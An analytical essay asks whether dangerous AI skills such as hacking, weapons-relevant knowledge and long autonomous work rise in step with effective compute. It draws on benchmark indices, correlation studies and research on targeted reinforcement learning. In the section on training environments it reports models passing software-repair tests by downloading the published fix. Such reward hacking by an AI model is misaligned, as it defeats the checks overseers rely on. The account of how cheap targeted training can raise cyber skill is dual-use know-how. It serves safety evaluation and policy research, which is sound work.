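# Whether dangerous AI capabilities advance in step with effective compute

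## What effective compute measures, and what "in step" could mean

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used to train an AI model and the efficiency of the training methods into a single measure. A developer can build a better model by increasing either one. If the methods become twice as efficient, the same amount of computation counts as twice as much effective compute.

Forecasters use effective compute to project the progress of large language models, and at least one AI company, Anthropic, has used it to decide when a new model needs thorough safety testing. Both uses assume that dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, rise in step with a model's other abilities. If they do, a single number is enough to anticipate all of them. But if a developer can raise one dangerous skill by itself, through carefully chosen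 training data or heavy computation when the model is used, modest effective compute is weak evidence that a model is safe. "In step" also has more than one meaning, and evidence that settles the question in one sense can leave it unresolved in another.

### Training compute and better methods

A language model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly additions and multiplications, used to train it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate this total. One uses how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. The other uses the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. The largest models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in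 AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, but marks the figure as speculative.

Algorithmic progress is the usual name for whatever lowers the training compute that a given performance requires. A better network design counts, and so does better filtering of the training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the standard definition of effective compute as a product:

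E = A × C

C is training compute in FLOP, A is the efficiency gain over a fixed baseline method, and E is effective compute, the amount the baseline would need for the same performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a fifth of the baseline's compute. Then A = 5 and E = 10²⁶. A year later the developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its methods have become four times as efficient, so A = 20 and E = 1.2 × 10²⁷. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, while training compute has tripled.

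Nobody knows how fast A grows. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by tracking the model that needed the least training compute to attain each level of an index of test scores. Thin data explain some of the disagreement, but A also has no single value, because it changes with the size of the training run, the baseline and the task.

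*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gain from an algorithmic improvement can depend on scale. The researchers trained small LSTMs, the design that dominated language modelling until about 2017, and small Transformers, the design that underlies today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a lenient target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the gap is about 77-fold. Other improvements seem to give much the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for modern scales rest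 on a very long extrapolation.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason, so a statement about effective compute needs to name its baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers shows A rising year after year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no algorithmic progress when measured against a Transformer, because only C has changed.

### One method, different gains on different tasks

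For the question of dangerous skills, the dependence on the task is the most important of these complications. The standard tool for studying it is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement that a given method brings on a given task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

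1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the performance p\* of a model with the same C and the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with the method on 10²⁴ FLOP does as well as a model trained without it on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is fivefold. Published results often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

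The same method can produce very different gains on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute on general science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematics. For InstructGPT, an early system that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, they estimate a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions, and no gain on many other language tests. These estimates rely on other people's experiments, which have various confounding factors, and Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any one of them, but a spread of three orders of magnitude would be hard to explain as noise.

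Reasoning training is a more recent and larger case. It uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach a model to work at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model trained this way, probably grew out of an earlier model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that, with little extra compute, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a school mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such gains into compute by fitting a curve of score against training compute for the GPT family and estimating how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate is roughly ten times as much on science and mathematics tests. For one Claude model, the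 gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reportedly saw minimal improvement on personal writing.

A model therefore has a single value of C but a separate value of A for each task. In the example above, the developer's methods might have A = 20 on an average of many tests and A = 60 on hacking challenges. The model's effective compute would then be 1.2 × 10²⁷ on the average and 3.6 × 10²⁷ for hacking, and both figures would be correct. The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) accordingly refers to performance on "relevant task(s)".

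One reason to expect the spread to persist is that much of what people call algorithmic progress may really be better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). A new optimizer probably helps with nearly everything, but data helps with some skills more than others, and developers now choose and manufacture it with particular tasks in mind. If Millidge is right, A should vary more from skill to skill than the word "algorithmic" suggests. He offers his argument as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

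### The dangerous skills, and what raises them

Three dangerous capabilities get most of the attention. One is offensive cyber skill, which includes finding weaknesses in software and building exploits, the code that uses a weakness to gain unauthorized access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate abilities, since a model can be good at one and mediocre at the other, and an attacker needs both.

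Scientific and biological skill becomes hazardous when it can be applied to weapons. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Giving that help requires factual knowledge, reasoning about experiments, and the ability to assist with practical laboratory work. A written test may measure only some of these abilities.

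Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to complete a long task without human help. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself runs.

A developer can improve any of these skills by training a bigger model or by targeted training, which means choosing data or reinforcement-learning tasks to raise that one skill. Other gains come after training. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Inference compute is the computation used when the model runs, for instance to produce a longer chain of reasoning or many candidate answers. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a program that rated 100 candidate solutions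 and submitted the best improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, at about 200 times the cost per answer. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test, and testers who do it carelessly will miss skills that a patient attacker would find.

Strictly, E = A × C excludes computation at use, because C covers only training. In practice, the effects of training and computation at use are hard to separate. The tenfold estimate for reasoning models combines the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking at use, and Epoch AI estimates that the two contributed roughly equally for one Claude model.

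### An index of test scores

A capability index ignores what went into a model and gives it one number, fitted from its scores on many benchmarks. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where players and puzzles can share a scale. A single benchmark separates models only while their scores lie between its floor and ceiling, which may last a few months. Linking easier benchmarks to harder ones through models tested on both gives a scale that covers years.

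Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Cₘ − D)))

Cₘ is the model's capability, given by its ECI, and is unrelated to the C that stands for compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises around that point. For instance, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

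A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and no release dates or compute figures. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

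Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, connect it to training compute with a simple equation:

Cₘ = k log F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. A baseline method with b = b₀ would need exp((Cₘ − b₀)/k) FLOP to reach capability Cₘ, which is the definition of effective compute. If the equation held perfectly, the index would be effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and there would be little reason to distinguish the two.

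The relationship holds only roughly. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. These estimates use the paper's original units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.65. A gap of 0.3 units between two models means a factor of about 4.5 in effective compute if k is 0.20, and about 12 if k is 0.12. The LSTM experiments suggest that k also changes with the network's design. Even a perfect conversion would give effective compute only for the index's mix of benchmarks, which contains almost no hacking.

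Most public evidence still has to rely on the index because C is missing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes compute data as much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

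If we infer effective compute from the index, finding that a skill follows effective compute shows only that the skill follows benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains, yet Ho and colleagues place it well ahead, at 2.65 against 2.09. We could conclude that A rose by more than C fell, but our evidence for the rise in A would be the higher score.

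### Three readings of "in step"

A domain index is calculated like the ECI, but only from benchmarks in one field. The domain residual is the domain index minus the ECI, and it measures how far a model's skill in that field is above or below the level expected from its ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and an ECI of 155. Its residual is +5, so it does mathematics as well as one would expect of a model with an ECI of 160. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, five points is about four months of progress at the frontier.

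Ho and colleagues found residuals in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software-repair benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at guessing where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for long agentic tasks, and predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does. However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the four axes became stable only after the analysts added assumptions about how human groups rank and how successive models improve.

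What a residual of a given size would prove depends on which of three claims is at issue.

**Shared trend.** Hazards and the capability index both rise over time. This is the weakest claim and the easiest to confirm, since newer models are better at almost everything. It can be true even if individual models lie ten points above or below the line. It is also easy to misread, because it concerns dates. Epoch AI puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend over time in cyber skill. That lead doesn't show that the model's cyber skill is high for its overall capability, since a model that is ahead of schedule on everything has a residual of zero.

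"In step" could mean that two models with the same capability index are equally dangerous, regardless of who made them or when. The differences between a model's measured hazard and the hazard predicted from its index would then have to be close to zero, apart from measurement error. A regulator or company that wants to infer hazard from a general score instead of testing for it needs this claim to be at least approximately true.

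**Route independence** is the claim that raising effective compute by a given factor raises a hazard by the same amount, whichever route the developer takes. Unlike the other two, it is about cause and effect. A developer might improve one copy of a model with more general training and another with hacking exercises, until both have gained equally on a broad average of tasks. If route independence holds, their cyber skills will also have risen equally, and the residual will not have changed in either copy. The best evidence comes from comparing one model before and after targeted training.

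Residuals near zero across existing models would support "equal index, equal hazard" but would be weak evidence for route independence, because developers tend to follow similar recipes and most have commercial reasons to want an all-round model. Small residuals may show only that nobody has yet tried hard to build a specialist. Route independence is already false for skills in general, since the same training data produced gains of 5 on science and 67 on mathematics. For hazards, it is not yet known how large a residual a determined developer could produce, at what cost, or whether the general index would also rise and reveal the effort. It might not, since Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low on the index despite great ability in their own field.

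The residual is an imperfect measure. The mathematics benchmarks are also part of the general index, so a gain in mathematics raises both indices, and the residual understates it. A domain needs only two benchmarks to get an index, so the index can be quite noisy. A more serious problem is that Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If a dangerous capability began to grow faster than general capability in all models at once, the average residual would stay near zero, and the change would show up only in measures with their own units, such as time horizons.

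## The view that hazards follow general capability

Breaking into a computer system or designing a biology experiment takes much of the same coding, reasoning and planning as ordinary work, so whatever makes a model better at ordinary work should also make it more dangerous. Plenty of statistical evidence supports this view. The causal argument is plausible but harder to test.

### What benchmark scores have in common

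The Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs had only five models in common, so their correlations are noisy.

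Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores across all the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component would hold about a twentieth of the variance if 20 benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they measured the same thing.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), so the component is close to a plain average. This is why an index with one number per model works as well as it does. Ho and colleagues chose a single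 number for simplicity, and their formula still accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on one with more than 40.

### From ordinary tests to dangerous ones

These benchmarks include almost nothing dangerous, so the view needs evidence that ordinary scores predict other kinds of skill. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, supplied some of the first. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Two equations connect these components to compute and to harder tasks:

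S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success = β · S + α

S is the model's position on the three components, and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family, and β and α to each task. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. But as in the "equal index, equal hazard" claim, though with three numbers instead of one, two models with the same S should do equally well on any task, whoever made them.

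The equations also give the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match another model on a task, which is the other model's effective compute with Llama 2 as the baseline. This value differs between tasks because β does.

Ruan and colleagues then tested the scheme on agents, which are models that take actions over many steps. They held out the best performers on two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from equations fitted to weaker models. The fitted equations gave heavy weight to a coding test. The scheme also predicted when models would master four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly with scale. Raw training compute was a much worse predictor, probably because model families differ so much in how efficiently they use compute. But the agents of the time were weak, and none of the tasks tested a dangerous capability.

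Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did look at hazards. Their main aim was to find out which safety benchmarks merely measure general capability, since a developer could then present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with the model's results on many safety tests. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Ren and colleagues counted a wrong answer as safer and so reported negative correlations. With the sign reversed, they are:

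| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are about as high as the one for an ordinary reading test (0.89). The method doesn't always find such high correlations. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, tended to fall slightly as capability rose, so more capable models had more knowledge of dangerous facts but were no harder to misuse.

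This is probably the most direct early evidence that a hazard follows both general capability and compute. But WMDP tests knowledge, and a model can answer questions about hacking without being able to hack. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of 2024, and almost any test of knowledge would give a high correlation over such a wide range.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) studied what models can do as agents rather than what they know. They first used 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks to check which measures best predicted the benchmark scores of later models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.068 for the first principal component, a measure of general capability, 0.102 for the logarithm of training compute and 0.146 for the release date. General capability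 therefore adds information beyond the release date.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from security competitions, in two steps. They used release date to predict a rating based on users' preferences, then used that rating to predict the score. They forecast a score of 66% for January 2026 with good elicitation, and 90% around December 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 76.5% of the exercises when Anthropic allowed it ten attempts at each. The forecast was probably too slow, though allowing ten attempts makes the comparison generous to the model. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might outpace their forecast if reasoning training spread. Even a clear miss would count against the view that hazards follow general capability only if the second step failed, because an error in the first step could mean that general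 capability rose faster than expected.

### Why a general gain should raise a hazard

Each of the three hazards combines more ordinary skills. To exploit a weakness in software, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do with strange input, write an attack and fix it when it fails. Working out why a biology experiment failed takes ordinary scientific reasoning, and working autonomously on long tasks takes planning and noticing one's own mistakes. If general training improves these skills, the dangerous capabilities should improve too, even if nobody intends it. Anthropic has explained Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill this way.

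A dangerous capability that combines several abilities can also rise faster than those abilities do. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each step with probability 0.8 completes the attack 11% of the time. At 0.9 per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. A hazard could therefore seem to appear suddenly while following general capability exactly, much like the "sudden" abilities that Ruan and colleagues were able to predict. The view can be correct even if the hazard and general capability rise at different rates, as long as the hazard is predictable from general capability.

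The argument is weaker where a hazard depends on something that general training doesn't supply. Claude Opus 5 may be an example. Anthropic says it avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable system, but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. General skill seems to have been enough to find vulnerabilities, while exploiting them may depend more on direct training. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

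The argument gives a reason to expect hazards to rise whenever general capability does, but it does not rule out a hazard rising while general capability stays the same.

### How much of the correlation comes from release dates

Correlations between benchmarks could reflect release dates, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages for a similar reason: older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI points this out about its own correlations, and notes that rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

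Later analyses have kept finding a dominant component, and two of them have tried to remove the effect of time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both fitted each benchmark's trend over release dates and analysed what was left. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger set of models without this correction. Before any correction, the results are as follows:

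| Analysis | Data | Share of variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | about 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 71% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
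| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |

Epoch AI's figure is the lowest, perhaps because its benchmarks are unusually varied and include video, computer use and a factory-building game.

Removing the time trend lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Zhu used a slightly different measure, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of that fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Time seems to explain part of the general component, but probably not most of it.

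Model size explains some of the rest. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the first component is partly a proxy for size. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Kearns's data dropped from 0.64 to 0.48 after the effect of size was removed.

Whether to correct for time and model size depends on the claim. If the claim is that hazards and general capability share a trend over time, correcting for time would remove the trend itself. Correcting for size is also inappropriate if the claim is that hazards rise with compute. The corrections matter for the claim of "equal index, equal hazard", which is about models close together in general capability. A correlation of 0.88 across models of very different strength is weak evidence about such models.

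Zhu's prediction test is more informative. It predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from an average of the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variation, but the typical error was still 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the spread among the models. If hazardous capabilities are about as predictable as these tasks, a general index can sort models into rough bands of danger but can't reliably show which of two similar models is more dangerous. A hazard test can also hide such differences when models score near its maximum. According to Epoch AI, many of the cyber benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated.

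Krakauer also suggests that the general component has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which left the newer models less room to differ. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a leaderboard captured in July 2026, makes a widespread collapse of the general component unlikely.

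### Whether one dimension is enough

Epoch AI's second component shows some of what a single number leaves out. It has positive weights on agentic tests, such as simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35), and negative weights on understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 scores lowest.

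The second component separates skill at long practical tasks from skill at mathematics and vision, so it bears directly on autonomy. Two models with the same ECI could differ in how well they work without help, and the difference seems to reflect what their developers chose to focus on. The evidence for this component is thin, however, because it was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared its results with components from random data of the same shape.

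Studies using other methods have also found more than one dimension. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for scores on a wide range of benchmarks with a few separate skills, including mathematics, instruction following and common-sense reasoning. Zhu found that three factors predicted held-out professional and agentic scores slightly better than one average did, explaining 81% of the variation rather than 77%, but the average did better with a different type of prediction model.

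The four-axis version of the ECI, which had a much larger advantage over a single index, puts the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry on the same axis as GPQA and FrontierMath. Large software repairs and freelance projects are on a separate agentic axis, and the other two axes cover abstract puzzles and older question-answering tests. If this arrangement is right, knowledge relevant to weapons follows general scientific ability, while autonomy follows a separate agentic ability. Harmless tests could still predict both hazards, but each hazard would need different tests.

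The four axes warrant caution. The analysis includes human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and doctoral-level science hard, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. Comparing models with people may therefore explain some of the need for extra axes. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different answers when it used three axes. With four, the runs produced the same axes, but four runs out of ten placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic one.

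### The deep and contingent readings

Even if a single dimension fully explained how models' scores vary, we still wouldn't know why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that are good at many things and developers pay to improve them all at once.

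Benchmark scores look roughly the same under both possibilities, so more correlations like those above will not distinguish between them. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained only to predict text from the web, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if general improvement were enough to raise every capability. However, training on this specialised data may itself produce broad improvement.

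Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the matter as open and reports some evidence of broad improvement. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed and that developers probably did not train them on. They also write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that skills transfer to new material, but neither involves a task very different from those in the training data. A better test would check whether a skill far from anything in the training data still rises with the general component. Such a test is difficult to arrange because developers don't publish their training data.

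If the deep reading is correct, the general index should remain a good guide to hazards even when a developer tries to build a specialist model, because there is no separate cyber or biological ability to raise. If the contingent reading is correct, a hazard follows the index only as long as developers keep investing in both general capability and the hazardous skill, or something close to that skill. Commercial coding is close to cyber skill, and medicine and drug research are close to the knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

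## The view that targeted methods can raise one hazard alone

A developer that mainly wanted a model to be good at hacking could spend its budget on hacking practice instead of general improvement. If that works, one hazard can rise while the capability index hardly moves. The mechanism is well understood, and targeted methods have long improved performance on some harmless tasks more than others, using little compute. Direct tests on hazards are rarer, and their results support the view less.

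### How practice on checkable tasks raises a skill

The most promising method is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Minerva* (2026), which uses it to train models that analyse cyber threats, describes the basic cycle. The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the better ones more likely. Nobody has to rate the answers, so the developer can repeat the cycle as often as it can afford to.

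In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes training its large models with 16 attempts at each task. Each model learns from differences between its own attempts.

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Rᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and R̄ is the average over all 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Xiaomi filters out both kinds of group.

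The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before training starts. If it never does, it gets no signal, however much computation the developer uses. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. At 10%, the model can learn from most of its tasks, and as it improves, it begins to succeed at harder ones too.

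Developers usually overcome this barrier by first training the model on demonstrations from a stronger one. Demonstrations alone are not enough, according to *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains a model to gain administrator control of Linux machines. A model that imitates a stronger one picks up its style more readily than its ability, and has no example to follow after making a mistake the stronger model never made. Training on its own attempts teaches it to recover from dead ends.

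The tasks also have to be numerous and varied, or the model will learn tricks that work only on a few of them. Each of Xiaomi's updates used 1,568 tasks and about 25,000 attempts, averaging more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The reinforcement learning for the largest model cost $2.6 million.

Hacking suits this method well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out, and because public records describe tens of thousands of confirmed bugs in open-source software. Biology suits it less, because a program can grade a written answer about an experiment, but showing whether the experiment works requires a laboratory. Long autonomous tasks often have checkable results, but each attempt is slow and expensive.

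### Whether tasks or compute are the bottleneck

If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, as Millidge argues, a sudden jump in one skill should usually occur because the developer started training on it. Larger training runs on general text bring broad but modest gains at steeply rising cost. Sharp gains, such as those in olympiad mathematics and software engineering during 2025, came in fields where developers could build practice tasks with automatic checks. On this account, large models have a lot of unused capacity that targeted practice puts to use.

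Compute would then matter less than having enough worked examples to get the model started and good environments, which are simulated settings with a goal and a reliable way to check whether the model has reached it. Neither requires a giant cluster of chips. A developer that already has the software for training coding agents could adapt it to hacking fairly easily, and its competitors could do the same once they saw it work.

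Xiaomi's experience shows why good training environments are hard to make. In early experiments, its models sometimes passed software repair tests by downloading the published fix, without exercising the skill. Xiaomi then built a separate agent to search the environments for such loopholes, and it took many rounds of repairs before the agent stopped finding new ones. Xiaomi has since published environments from several fields along with its training software, which makes good environments easier for others to obtain.

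The weak point in the argument is inferring from a sudden jump that targeted methods caused it. General progress can also produce sudden jumps, as the example of the ten-step attack showed. Outsiders can rarely determine the cause because developers seldom publish their training tasks, and this is part of the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill. Experiments that change the training and measure the result are more informative.

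### Cheap, uneven gains on harmless tasks

The survey by Davidson and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the broadest collections of such comparisons. It covers methods that developers applied after a model's initial training, and estimates the compute they require and their compute-equivalent gain. The one-time compute requirement was typically below 1% of the original training compute.

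| Method | Where the gain was large | Where it was small or absent | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic and dates: more than 20× | Translation: none | about 0.1% |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | One text-prediction test: more than 43× | Two other tests: almost none | under 3.3% |
| Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Following instructions: more than 3,900× | Many language tests: none | about 0.3% |
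| Cleaned scientific text | Mathematics: more than 67× | General science: about 5× | about 10% |
| Coding puzzles written by the model itself | Coding: more than 22× | No comparison | about 0.04% |

The last method closely resembles today's reinforcement learning. The model wrote coding puzzles and proposed solutions, a program ran the solutions, and the model trained on the ones that worked. In a related experiment, a small model's score on a coding test rose from 7.5% to 21.5% after it trained on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had first removed the wrong ones.

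These gains probably overstate what targeted training can do. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. A gain can also be huge because extra compute barely helps on that test, which makes even a modest improvement look equivalent to an enormous training run. One extrapolation, for cleaned scientific text combined with majority voting, gives a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their extrapolated figures seem implausibly high.

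The measure also can't be applied when a method makes a new kind of task possible. The survey describes an agent that controlled laboratory equipment and synthesized several chemicals. A language model without the equipment can't do that at any scale, so its compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated. Some hazards might also arise from methods that make new kinds of tasks possible.

Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning training is a central value for a few science and mathematics benchmarks. For o1 compared with GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about ninefold. Across the comparisons between Claude models, estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training itself added less than 20% to the compute of most models in its analysis. *How far can reasoning models scale*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that this training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or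 roughly $1 million, for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

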